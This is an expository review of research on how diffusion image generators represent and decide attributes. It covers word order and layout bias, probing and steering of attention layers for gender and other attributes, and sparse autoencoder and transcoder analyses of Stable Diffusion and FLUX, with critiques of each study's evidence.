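Scene words can change how a subject looks. In *Consistent Text-to-Image Generation via Scene De-Contextualization* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2025), Stable Diffusion XL generated the same person in different clothes depending on the place and season. The paper's prompts describe the subject first and then the scene, as in "a photo of a dog" followed by "chasing a frisbee in a park".

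They explain the influence by splitting the output of attention at a position that belongs to the subject into two terms:

$$O = \alpha_{\text{id}}^{\top} V_{\text{id}} + \alpha_{\text{sc}}^{\top} V_{\text{sc}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ stands for attention weights and $V$ for values, with "id" marking the subject's words and "sc" the scene's. Tang and colleagues argue that the scene term affects the subject unless the scene words have zero weight or the value matrix removes everything in them that could affect the subject. They consider either case unlikely in a trained model.

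In a CLIP encoder, however, a word's attention weight on any later word is exactly zero. Stable Diffusion XL uses two CLIP encoders, so when the subject comes first, the scene words after it can't affect the subject's vector. The change of clothes must come from the U-Net, where image positions on the person can attend to the scene words and to the end marker.

If the prompt begins with the scene, the encoder can also mix the scene into the subject's vector. Comparing scene-first and subject-first prompts would therefore help show how much the encoder adds, provided the comparison accounts for the general advantage of whatever comes first. The proposed remedy edits only the subject's vectors. It reduced the average difference between pictures of the same subject from 0.278 to 0.259, a modest gain consistent with much of the scene's influence arriving by another route.

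### The first-named object goes on the left

Word order also affects layout in newer models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Order Is Not Layout*, found that image generators tend to put the first-named person, animal or thing on the left, which they call order-to-space bias. Their benchmark has 4,300 cases, of which 2,100 test generating a picture from text and the rest test editing an existing one.

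In 1,700 of the text cases, the prompt gives no reason to prefer either side, as in "a cat is standing and a dog is standing". The homogenisation score measures how far the results depart from an even split:

$$\text{Hom} = 100 \cdot \left|\frac{N_L - N_R}{N_L + N_R}\right|,$$

where $N_L$ and $N_R$ count the pictures with the first-named entity on the left and on the right. A score of 0 means an even split and 100 means that the layout is always the same. FLUX.1-dev scored 88.8, which corresponds to (100 + 88.8) / 2 = 94.4 per cent of pictures with the same arrangement.

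The other 400 text cases have a conventional layout. On a clock face, for example, the 9 is on the left and the 3 on the right. Each case has two prompts with the same correct picture, one naming the entities from left to right and the other naming them in reverse.

| Model | Homogenisation | Share with the more common layout | Correct, order fits convention | Correct, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
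| Stable Diffusion XL | 52.6 | 76.3% | 83.3% | 23.6% |
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4 | 85.2% | 87.7% | 18.2% |
| Kling 2 | 77.2 | 88.6% | 93.6% | 14.1% |
| Nano Banana | 81.0 | 90.5% | 93.2% | 17.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 84.2 | 92.1% | 84.8% | 21.1% |
| GPT-Image | 86.4 | 93.2% | 79.5% | 15.3% |
| Midjourney 7 | 86.8 | 93.4% | 90.2% | 21.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 88.8 | 94.4% | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 91.6 | 95.8% | 81.8% | 28.2% |

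The high scores in the fourth column are weak evidence that the models follow the convention. A model that ignored the convention and put the first-named entity on the left 80 per cent of the time would be correct in 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. Whatever the percentage, the two scores for such a model would add up to 100. For the nine models, they add up to between 95 and 112, so the convention seems to have had little effect on the layout.

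A vision-language model labelled the pictures, excluding those where an entity was missing or the layout was unclear. Its labels agreed well with experts' labels on a sample of 2,400, but slightly overstated the bias. On the neutral text prompts in that sample, the model's labels gave a score of 94.2, and the experts' labels gave 90.3.

Order mattered less when the models edited an existing picture, because the picture already fixes who is on which side. When asked to give two subjects different actions, the models were correct 73.5 to 96.3 per cent of the time if the prompt followed the picture's left-to-right order. Reversing the order lowered this by 4.4 to 14.8 percentage points.

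GPT-Image and Nano Banana may not be pure diffusion models, so their results are weaker evidence about diffusion. The bias is also strong in FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, which are diffusion transformers. All of the tests concern the placement and actions of entities, so they don't show whether naming a colour or style first makes it stronger.

### Where the left-right bias comes from

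One-way encoders explain this bias poorly, although they help to explain the missing animals. Stable Diffusion XL uses only one-way encoders, yet it scored lowest of the nine models. FLUX.1-dev scored among the highest, even though it gets its per-token vectors from T5, which lets each word draw on the words both before and after it.

Training captions are a more likely source of the tendency to put the first-named entity on the left. Zhang and colleagues searched two large public collections of captioned images, LAION and DataComp, for pictures of two entities side by side whose captions name both. The first-named entity was on the left in 89.2 per cent of 23,020 LAION pairs and 87.2 per cent of 10,150 DataComp pairs. A model trained on such data would learn this arrangement even if its encoder had no preference for earlier words.

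This is a correlation, and the developers of several of the nine models have not published their training data. Six of the models also followed one layout more often than the LAION captions do, so training or guidance may have amplified the pattern.

### When order fixes the layout

To find out when the order takes effect, the team reversed the two entities in the prompt partway through denoising in FLUX.1-dev. They used 500 samples that had shown the bias and kept everything else the same. In a second experiment, they began with a neutral prompt, such as "two people in a park", and switched to "a man and a woman in a park" at the same points. They ran both experiments in both directions, so each cell has two figures:

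| Prompt switched at step | Layout follows the reversed order | Homogenisation after a neutral start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0%, 23.0% | 28.8, 31.1 |
| 2 | 14.8%, 17.8% | 21.8, 15.7 |
| 3 | 11.1%, 5.5% | 27.2, 20.0 |
| 4 | 3.2%, 2.4% | 34.1, 27.1 |
| 5 | 2.2%, 1.2% | 39.1, 41.6 |

Only about a quarter of the pictures followed the new word order even when the switch came at step 1, and almost none did when it came at step 5. This agrees with the earlier evidence that layout forms first, and with Sammani and colleagues' finding that FLUX.1 fixes most concepts early. An experiment that changes word order after the first few steps would therefore miss nearly all of the effect of word order on layout.

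Delaying the names of the entities reduced the effect of word order. Starting with a neutral prompt and switching to the named one at step 2 lowered the scores from 89.9 and 85.0 to 21.8 and 15.7, so about 58 to 61 per cent of pictures had the more common layout. The team thinks the neutral prompt first establishes two similar figures, and the model then decides which is the man and which is the woman without using the order to place them.

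The remedy was less effective when the switch came later, and the reason is unclear. Because the score ignores direction, it doesn't show whether the first-named entity was on the left again or whether the neutral prompt had introduced a different positional bias. The score also excludes pictures missing one of the entities, and these could be more common after a late switch.

### Training with mirrored pictures

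The other remedy is to fine-tune the model. Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 captioned pictures of two entities side by side and added a mirror image of each with the same caption, so that pictures captioned "a man and a woman" had the man on the left as often as on the right. They used these pictures to train LoRAs for FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image.

| | FLUX.1-dev before | FLUX.1-dev after | Qwen-Image before | Qwen-Image after |
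|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 88.8 | 47.4 | 91.6 | 50.8 |
| Correct, order fits convention | 79.8% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 84.7% |
| Correct, order reversed | 24.7% | 49.3% | 28.2% | 57.7% |

The training roughly halved the scores, although about three-quarters of the pictures still had the more common layout. After it, the two correctness figures add up to 132.5 for FLUX.1-dev and 142.4 for Qwen-Image. The conventional layouts of things such as clock faces had more influence once word order had less. An automatic measure of image quality showed no decline. However, mirroring reverses any lettering in a training picture, and a general quality score might not detect damage to lettering.

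The team left the text encoders unchanged, so the training must have weakened the link between order and position in the denoising network. Word order can therefore affect a picture through CLIP's encoder, which helps determine which of two animals appears at all, and through the denoising network, which converts the order of names into left and right. The mirror method is not directly useful for testing colour or style, because mirroring a picture changes neither.

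## Probes for attributes the prompt leaves open

Word order can only affect attributes that the prompt mentions. The prompt "A photo of flowers" contains no colour word, yet the flowers in the picture have a colour. Prompt replacement can't trace that colour because there is no word to replace. Researchers have therefore looked for such attributes in the network's activations, starting with models that take no prompt.

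### The bottleneck of the U-Net

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, studied U-Nets that each generate one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs or churches. To make a face smile without retraining the network, they added a vector, $\Delta h$, to the activations at the bottleneck, the innermost part of the U-Net, where the grid is 8 × 8. They called the space of these activations h-space.

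A small extra network learned to produce $\Delta h$. Its training used CLIP to match the change in the picture to the change in text from "face" to "smiling face". Text therefore helped define the target, but the image generator itself received no text.

The researchers first had to overcome a quirk of the sampler, which uses the predicted noise twice in each step:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t.$$

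Here $P_t$ is an estimate of the finished image, with the predicted noise removed, and $D_t$ is the part of that noise the sampler puts back. $\alpha_t$ measures how much of the image remains at step $t$. If $\alpha$ goes from 0.50 to 0.51 in one step, raising the predicted noise by 1 lowers the first term by 0.714 and raises the second by 0.700, so the two changes almost cancel. Kwon, Jeong and Uh avoided this cancellation by using the altered prediction in $P_t$ and the original one in $D_t$. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) later reported that edits at the bottleneck also work without this adjustment, though the adjustment makes them stronger.

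The same $\Delta h$ had the same effect on different faces. A larger multiple gave a broader smile, and a negative one reduced the smile, although training had not covered negative values. Vectors for different attributes could be added, and a single vector averaged over the denoising steps worked nearly as well as a separate one for each step. Later steering methods rely on these properties.

Kwon, Jeong and Uh also tried other parts of the U-Net. In their numbering, which differs from L1 to L16, the bottleneck is layer 8. Training the edit on layers 1 to 6 hardly changed the pictures. Layers 7 and 9 gave the right change but were hard to tune, and later layers produced severe artefacts. The comparison consists of example pictures and concerns attributes of the main object. They acknowledge that their edits seldom changed the overall style or the surroundings.

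The U-Net's skip connections may partly explain this limit. They carry activations directly from the contracting side to the expanding side, so not all information passes through the bottleneck, as *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out. A search confined to the bottleneck could miss a colour or style carried by the skip connections.

### Depth and foreground objects

A prompt such as "car in the street" gives no distances, but the picture usually has a convincing foreground and background. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used linear probes to test whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents this depth internally. They generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each and kept the 617 suitable ones. One existing vision model outlined the main object in each finished image, and another estimated the depth at every point.

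The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps, using 246 images, and tested the probes on the other 371. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. The probes averaged 0.84 by step 5 and 0.85 at the last step.

At step 2, a probe could already outline an object that the vision model could not detect in the noisy picture decoded at that step. In a picture of a hotel room, a probe recovered the depth at step 5, whereas the vision model could recover it only from the picture decoded at step 11. Probes trained on a network with random weights reached a Dice coefficient of at most 0.30, so the result isn't just due to having many activations to choose from.

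To test whether the model uses this information, they then shifted each object's outline by about 100 pixels and adjusted the self-attention activations on the expanding side until the probes predicted the shifted outline. Doing this in the first five steps was enough to move the object. Over 1,855 trials, the median Dice coefficient between the shifted outline and the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original picture. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone, but it does not show which layer is responsible, because the intervention changed several at once, and the study did not probe cross-attention.

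### From an open prompt to a steering direction

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues applied probes to choices such as a person's gender in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026). Their main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and followed these steps:

1. Generate about 3,000 images from underspecified prompts such as "a photo of a person", and save the activations after each attention layer at each step.
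2. Label the finished images with a separate classifier, for example as showing a woman or a man.
3. Average each layer's activations over all image positions, and train one probe per layer and step to predict the label.
4. Rank the layers by the accuracy of their probes and select the best two to four.
5. Generate new images while adding the probe's direction to the activations of the selected layers.

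If a probe has the weight vector $w$, the steered activations are

$$H' = H + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ now stands for the strength of the steering. For example, the weights (3, 4) have length 5 and give the direction (0.6, 0.8). With $\alpha = 10$, steering adds (6, 8) to the activations. The team added the vector only in the prompted pass, so classifier-free guidance amplified its effect.

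Steering began after the first 15 steps because the probes were less accurate before then. A later start also preserved more of the original composition. Gender thus seems to become readable later than the outline of the main object, which fits Sammani and colleagues' finding that gender becomes fixed around the middle of denoising. But the probes average over positions, which discards any early clue that depends on location, such as the outline of long hair. The model may therefore determine gender before these probes can detect it.

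For gender, the team selected the self-attention layers in the same blocks as L7 to L10. The layers for age and race came from the same group, except for one next to L5. All of these layers are coarse, and they overlap with L6 to L8, where Voynov and colleagues found that object words have their main effect.

However, the ranking may favour coarse layers. According to Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, self-attention in Stable Diffusion 1 has 1,280 numbers per position on the two coarsest grids and 320 on the finest, so a probe on the coarsest grids has four times as many inputs as one on the finest. This advantage is more serious because Zaleska and colleagues describe ranking the layers by accuracy on the training images, which a probe with more inputs can fit more closely. Giving every probe the same number of inputs would make the comparison fairer.

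### Self-attention against cross-attention

Self-attention and cross-attention layers in the same block have the same number of outputs, so comparing them avoids this problem. Probes predicted gender considerably better after self-attention than after cross-attention, and for both kinds of layer they performed best near the middle of the U-Net.

The team then steered one kind of layer or the other in the same blocks. They measured bias as fairness discrepancy, the distance between the groups' actual and target shares. For two groups and an even target, it equals $\sqrt{2}\,|p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is one group's share. The table also includes a separate experiment in which they fine-tuned the layers instead of steering them.

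| Intervention in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

For gender, the unaltered model's score corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10. Steering cross-attention changed this to 76 to 24, and steering self-attention changed it to 56 to 44. Both methods changed the pictures by a similar amount, with a CLIP similarity to the originals of 0.863 for cross-attention and 0.856 for self-attention, so the strength of the intervention doesn't fully explain why self-attention gave a more even split.

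These scores measure how reliably steering changes the attribute. They don't show that the model has become neutral, because the team chose a target group at random for each batch of images. If steering towards women and towards men both worked every time, the split would be even regardless of the model's bias without steering.

Fine-tuning gave less consistent results. Fine-tuning self-attention helped more than fine-tuning cross-attention for gender, but less for age and race, and it left the age score slightly worse than with no intervention. If self-attention were the "true locus of these decisions", as Zaleska and colleagues put it, one might expect fine-tuning it to help most for all three attributes. However, the test is not clean, because the training data paired pictures generated from "a face of a young doctor" with the prompt "a face of a doctor". This teaches the model a new link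 between text and image, which cross-attention may be better suited to learning.

### What the noise and the prompt contribute

Zaleska and colleagues reason that when the prompt doesn't mention gender, cross-attention provides no information about it, so the person's gender must come from the starting noise. In their account, self-attention combines scattered clues, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, into a consistent person.

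The first part of this argument is only partly convincing. A cross-attention layer averages the same text values for every image generated from one prompt, and only the attention weights differ. A probe on the layer's output therefore has little information to distinguish one image from another, which alone could explain much of the difference in accuracy.

A probe can also detect only what varies between images. Suppose the vector for "person" pushes every picture equally towards a man. This could cause much of the 90-to-10 split, but no probe could detect it, because pictures of women would have received the same push. Orgad and colleagues changed the default colour of roses to blue by editing only the cross-attention layers, which shows that a default can depend on those layers.

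A prompt's wording can affect the gender of the person drawn even when none of its words are gendered. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that GPT Image 1.5 drew men more than 60 per cent of the time for "a person", "a human being" and "an individual", but less than half the time for "someone". Random noise can't explain a difference between prompts. The system is closed, though, and may rewrite a prompt before generating the picture.

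There is also evidence that the starting noise affects attributes the prompt leaves open. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a procedure that adjusts this noise until a neutral prompt produces a person of a chosen race and gender. The procedure can fail, particularly when the model rarely draws that combination for the occupation in the prompt. How easily the noise can change these attributes therefore depends on what the model has learned to associate with the prompt.

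In an earlier study, Liu and colleagues could hardly identify a colour from Stable Diffusion's self-attention maps. Their classifiers averaged about 10 per cent accuracy across the five colours reported, no better than guessing among the ten possible ones. Self-attention may appear more important in Zaleska and colleagues' study because they read the layers' outputs, while Liu and colleagues read the attention weights. The weights show which positions draw on which others, and recolouring a car need not change that. The outputs also contain information about what is at those positions. The prompts in the earlier study also named the colours, so it did not test colours left open by the prompt.

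### Presidents, dogs and larger models

Zaleska and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion XL on "a photo of the USA president", which usually produces Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. They trained probes to distinguish Obama from the others, then steered 100 images towards Obama using different sets of the model's 70 self-attention layers.

| Layers steered | Steering succeeded | Similarity to the original pictures |
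|---|---|---|
| 20 highest-ranked | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Steering all the layers worked most often but did much more damage to the pictures. Steering only the 20 highest-ranked layers succeeded nearly as often with less damage, which is good evidence that the ranking is useful. The success rate for random layers is harder to interpret, because some of the original pictures may already have shown Obama and a random set of 20 layers would include about six of the highest-ranked ones on average. Steering random layers also changed the pictures least, so stronger steering might have raised their success rate. Comparing the sets at equal similarity to the originals would settle this.

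The method also works on diffusion transformers. In FLUX, steering ten selected blocks towards women raised their share from 61 to 98 per cent, and steering towards men raised theirs from 39 to 95 per cent. In example pictures from SANA, steering six of the 20 self-attention layers changed the background less than steering all of them. The method also works on subjects other than people. In Stable Diffusion XL, steering ten layers changed a dog's pose.

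The FLUX result can't show whether self-attention matters more than cross-attention, because joint attention combines the two in one operation. The text vectors may stop being neutral during generation, as Chen and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion 3.

### Does naming an attribute change the mechanism?

Zaleska and colleagues argue more broadly that the model uses one mechanism when the prompt names an attribute and another when it leaves the attribute open. This claim affects every prompt-dependent method. If it is right, prompt replacement could correctly locate the effect of the word "woman" and still give the wrong location for the process that produces a woman when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

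For gender, the researchers took images the model had generated from "a photo of a person" and CLIP had classified as showing a man. They trained probes to distinguish the activations behind these images from those produced by "a photo of a man". They did the same for seven other descriptions.

| Description in the specific prompt | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
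| Sad | 73.69% | 56.77% |
| Man | 70.37% | 62.08% |
| Older | 84.24% | 68.63% |
| Woman | 73.37% | 70.54% |
| Happy | 80.38% | 79.30% |
| Light-haired | 88.79% | 80.40% |
| Dark-haired | 92.84% | 88.63% |
| Younger | 82.85% | 88.86% |

The probes could generally tell the two sources apart more often than the 50% expected from guessing, though only barely for "sad". Zaleska and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms are distinct. That does not follow, because the same mechanism will produce different activations when it receives different text. The probe may just be detecting the extra word.

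Classifiers can easily pick up such traces of a word. Liu and colleagues' classifiers often identified a car's colour from the map for the colour word, but they were right only about 10 per cent of the time with the map for "a", which comes before the colour word and so can't carry the colour. This suggests that the classifiers mainly recognised the encoding of the word rather than the colour of the car. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* found that details from the prompt were about equally readable early and late in denoising in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

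The pictures may also differ in ways unrelated to how the model chose the attribute. "A photo of an older person" could produce people who are older, on average, than those CLIP classifies as old when the prompt leaves age open. A simple control would be to train a probe to distinguish "a photo of a person" from "a picture of a person". If that probe were about as accurate, the accuracies in the table would not be evidence of separate mechanisms.

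Another experiment by the team suggests a shared representation. They trained gender probes on images from either open prompts or prompts that named the gender, then steered the same layers with the same strength and starting step. The fairness discrepancy was 0.089 with probes trained on the open prompts' images and 0.087 with those trained on the specific prompts' images. If the model used entirely separate mechanisms for specified and unspecified gender, a direction learned from prompts containing "woman" should have had little effect on prompts containing only "person".

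Open prompts did keep the pictures closer to the originals, with a CLIP similarity of 0.883 compared with 0.850 for specific prompts. Some of the specific prompts also mentioned clothes, facial expressions or lighting, as in "photo of a woman taken in warm sunset light", so the direction learned from them may have included more than gender. This is a practical reason to train probes on open prompts, whether or not the mechanisms differ.

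### How much of the evidence is prompt-free

The paper's main comparison with other methods reports a gender score of 0.087. That score and the three accompanying measures of image quality and similarity match the experiment with specific prompts, not the one with open prompts, so the result seems to come from probes trained on prompts that named the gender. Open prompts gave a similar score, 0.089, but using specific prompts for the main result weakens the case that the method needs to avoid naming the attribute.

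Stable Diffusion rarely drew old people when the prompt left age unspecified, so the team added prompts that hinted at age, such as "a person with gray hair". A probe trained on the resulting pictures could learn to detect grey hair, or the words for it, instead of age.

Other methods in the comparison achieved a lower fairness discrepancy by working at the U-Net's bottleneck, which Kwon, Jeong and Uh had also used. One of them, DiffLens, scored 0.046 for gender and 0.049 for age, compared with 0.087 and 0.133 for the self-attention method. Another scored 0.175 for race, compared with 0.266. Zaleska and colleagues argue that their method best balances reducing bias with preserving the picture. Even so, these scores show that attributes the prompt leaves open can also be changed effectively outside the selected self-attention layers.

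The team also compared their approach with prompt replacement. They gave one cross-attention layer a prompt that named the gender, while the others received a neutral occupation prompt such as "portrait of a doctor". In SANA, changing the prompt at a single layer turned a male doctor into a woman. They then fine-tuned the Stable Diffusion 1.5 layers where replacement had the most effect. This gave a gender score of 0.515, compared with 0.542 for random layers and 0.535 for the probe-selected layers in the main comparison. The differences are small, but they give no sign that prompt replacement led to a worse choice of layers for fine-tuning.

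A stricter test would apply the same direction to prompts that leave the attribute open and to prompts that name a competing one. *D-Scope* (2026) does this in a benchmark of 1,000 cases for diffusion transformers, with five prompts of each type per concept. For example, one prompt describes "a single rose in a garden", while its counterpart specifies a closed rose bud. To test colour, a researcher could learn a direction for red from "a photo of flowers" and then apply it to "a photo of white flowers". Zaleska and colleagues introduce the problem with the colour of flowers, but their fairness and success scores all concern people.

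## Features and answers read from activations

A linear probe can only find an attribute that a researcher has chosen and labelled beforehand. Sparse autoencoders instead break a layer's activations into thousands of recurring parts, and researchers then work out what each part stands for. A more recent method trains a language model to answer plain-English questions about the activations, such as what colour the flowers in the image will be.

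### How a sparse autoencoder works

Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents each position on its coarsest grids with 1,280 numbers, and no single number needs to mean "red" or "fur". The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

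$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values, and $b$ is a learned offset. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features, which together form the dictionary. Training mainly minimises the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ and needs no labels.

Suppose an activation is $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary has three features, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the encoder uses the same three vectors and $b$ is zero, their scores are 3, 4 and 5. With $k = 1$, the encoder keeps only the largest score, and the decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$. If the third feature is active wherever a picture is red, a researcher can label it "red", then add more of it during generation to test whether the picture becomes redder.

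### Layout in the first pass

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the three blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that contain L6, L7 and L8, the layers whose prompt determined the object in Voynov and colleagues' picture of a red lizard. Using 200,000 captions, they recorded what each block added to the activations at the start, middle and end of denoising. They trained a separate dictionary of 5,120 features for each combination of block and time.

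To label the features, they generated 40,000 more images and used existing vision models to outline the objects. For example, they labelled a feature "church" if the area where it was active overlapped with churches at an IoU above 0.5. They could then take a new prompt and use the active features to predict where each noun's object would appear.

In the first pass, before the sampler had removed any noise, the features at L7 predicted where the objects would be with an IoU of about 0.26. An estimate of the finished image at that point shows nothing recognisable. The prediction is rough because L7 has only 64 positions. For comparison, a mask over the whole picture scored about 0.20 in Tang and colleagues' DAAM test, which used other images. The accuracy of the L7 predictions rose until about the middle of denoising and then levelled off.

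The team also tested whether the features affect the picture. To move an object, they strengthened its features in one quarter of the grid at L7 and weakened them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a feature for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes at every position.

| | First 40% of denoising | 40–80% | Last 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | 80% | 35% | 23% |
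| Picture closer to the target style | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Average gain in CLIP similarity to the style | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Visual change to the picture (0 = none) | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

The layout result agrees with the prompt-switching studies, although the early edits were ten times as strong as the middle ones. For style, any gain in CLIP similarity counted as a success, so the size of the gain is more informative than the success rate. The gain was three times as large in the middle stage, while early style edits mostly rearranged the picture.

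This puts style later than Agarwal and colleagues did (in the first 40 per cent) and mostly earlier than Zhang and colleagues did (at the end). But those studies changed the words, while Tinaz and colleagues added a direction to one block. They also used a separate dictionary for each stage and matched features across dictionaries by how similar their labels were. The early "cartoon" feature may therefore not correspond well to the one from the middle stage.

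The study did not test colour, and its labelling method would not work well for it. The labels come from object-detection models, so a feature that is active on everything red would get no suitable label. The team had to look at example images to help choose the style features.

### Composition, detail and colour in SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo is a version of Stable Diffusion XL that can generate a picture in one step. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on four of its 11 transformer blocks, using 1.5 million captions. These blocks are inner blocks 2 to 5 in the numbering that Frenkel and colleagues used for B-LoRA.

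| Block | Apparent role | Colour spread | Texture score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | composition | 86.2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | unclear | 84.7 | 0.14 |
| 4 | local detail | 86.3 | 0.18 |
| 5 | colour, texture and style | 73.8 | 0.20 |

The team inferred the roles partly by disabling each block and looking at the result. The two measurements give more systematic evidence. For the colour spread, the team took images in which a feature was highly active and measured how far the pixels in the active area differed from their average colour, on a scale from 0 to 765. Random images scored 90.7. By this measure, features in block 5 were the most consistent in colour, but the difference is moderate.

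For the texture score, the researchers gave the model an empty prompt, switched on one feature and used CLIP to compare the resulting picture with the word "texture". Block 5 scored highest, but the measure is crude, since real photographs of textures scored only 0.18. Neither test used a prompt that named a colour or texture.

In a further test, the team generated pairs of pictures from the same starting noise and two prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They ranked the features by how much more active they were in one picture than in the other, then copied the top ones from the first picture into the second. Block 5 supplied the most features for changes of colour, material, background and style, while block 4 supplied the most for changes to objects and poses. The colour comparison used 30 pairs.

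Block 2 supplied few features in this test, although changing its features by hand strongly affected composition. It probably supplied few because the two pictures in each pair already had much the same composition, so composition features ranked low. A test built from paired prompts can detect only the blocks that handle the difference between the prompts.

The roles agree well with earlier evidence about Stable Diffusion XL. Frenkel and colleagues had linked block 5 with colour and block 4 with content by replacing prompts, and Wang and colleagues had linked block 2 with layout by using reference pictures. Surkov and colleagues began with some expectations because, as they note, users of the model already knew of a "composition" block and a "style" block. But the features came from training without attribute labels, which makes the agreement more convincing.

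In SDXL Turbo, composition seems to form first, then detail, then colour, from block to block within one pass. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar order from step to step in a slower model. The features also worked in the full Stable Diffusion XL without further training, but there classifier-free guidance affected the result. A "tiger texture" feature produced a visible texture when added only to the prompted pass, but not when added to both the prompted and the blank pass, even at double strength.

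Labelling was again a problem. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, produced usable labels for block 2, such as "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs", but not for the other blocks. The block most closely linked with colour and style therefore has no usable automatic labels. Even in block 2, a feature was active on average in only 60 per cent of the pictures the team generated from captions that fitted its label, compared with 6 per cent for a random baseline.

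### One dictionary for several blocks

Separate dictionaries make it hard to follow an attribute through the network, because feature 100 in one block is unrelated to feature 100 in another. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) trained a single dictionary of 10,240 features for the same four blocks of Stable Diffusion XL and all 50 denoising steps. A small adapter for each block adjusts its activations before they reach the shared encoder, and a further correction varies with the denoising step.

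The shared dictionary left 40.0 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 49.2 per cent for separate dictionaries. The separate dictionaries ran in SDXL Turbo's one-step setting, so the two figures describe different activations. In both cases, the features leave out a large part of what these blocks compute.

To find the features for a concept, Lei and Yao used two sets of prompts that differed only in that concept. They scored each feature by subtracting its share of the total activation without the concept from its share with it. If a feature accounts for 4 per cent of the activation with "horse" in the prompts and 1 per cent without it, its score is 0.03. They did this at each block, averaged the scores over the denoising steps and kept the ten highest-scoring features.

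Block 2 contributed more than any other block to most concepts, but its share generally fell during denoising while the shares of blocks 3 and 5 grew. For a train or a horse, for example, one feature in block 2 was strong early and faded as another in block 5 became stronger. If a researcher measures only one step, the block they assign to an object could therefore depend on which step they chose.

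When Lei and Yao suppressed the features for a green truck, the truck disappeared but the green remained, both in the background and where the truck had been. This suggests that colour and object have at least partly separate features. However, this is a single example, and the suppressed features came from prompts chosen to isolate the truck.

Style was much harder to remove. In tests on cyberpunk, Monet, ukiyo-e, Van Gogh and watercolour styles, raising the number of suppressed features from ten to 50 per block generally weakened the style but did not remove it. Suppression can be effective, since it reduced the number of pictures flagged for nudity from 59 to one on a set of 142 prompts. Lei and Yao attribute the difficulty to style being spread over many features for light, colour, texture and outline. Their method also excludes features that are active more than 90 per cent of the time,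 which may discard some that a style depends on.

The selection also depends on the starting noise. Two sets of features selected with different noise had a Jaccard overlap (shared features divided by all features in either set) of 0.525, or about seven in common out of ten. Lei and Yao therefore averaged over several samples of starting noise.

### Tracing red through FLUX.1

A dictionary shows which features are active, but not how one leads to another. *DifFRACT* addresses this with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activations. Replacing the layer with its transcoder lets researchers calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one.

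The researchers trained transcoders for the first 16 double-stream blocks of FLUX.1's fast version, with separate ones for text and image. For a given picture and step, they held the attention weights fixed, which makes the remaining path between features linear. An earlier feature $i$ then contributes

$$A_i = z_i\,w_i$$

to the later feature, where $z_i$ is its activation and $w_i$ is the strength of the path between them. A feature with an activation of 3 and a path strength of 0.5 contributes 1.5, while one with 2 and −0.4 contributes −0.8. Repeating the calculation for the earlier features gives a graph of how the later one came about.

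An image feature in block 10 of FLUX.1 is active on red areas of any object. Its graph traces back to text features for the word "red", for neighbouring colours such as orange, and for things that are usually red, such as tomatoes. For the prompt "a white stop sign", features at "stop sign" increased the red feature and features for "white" reduced it. The "stop sign" features often had the stronger effect, so FLUX.1 drew a red sign.

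The researchers then tried to correct eight such prompts, with 30 starting points each. They reversed the red feature, either alone or with three text features chosen in different ways. An annotator judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Features reversed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
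| Red and the three most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red and the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

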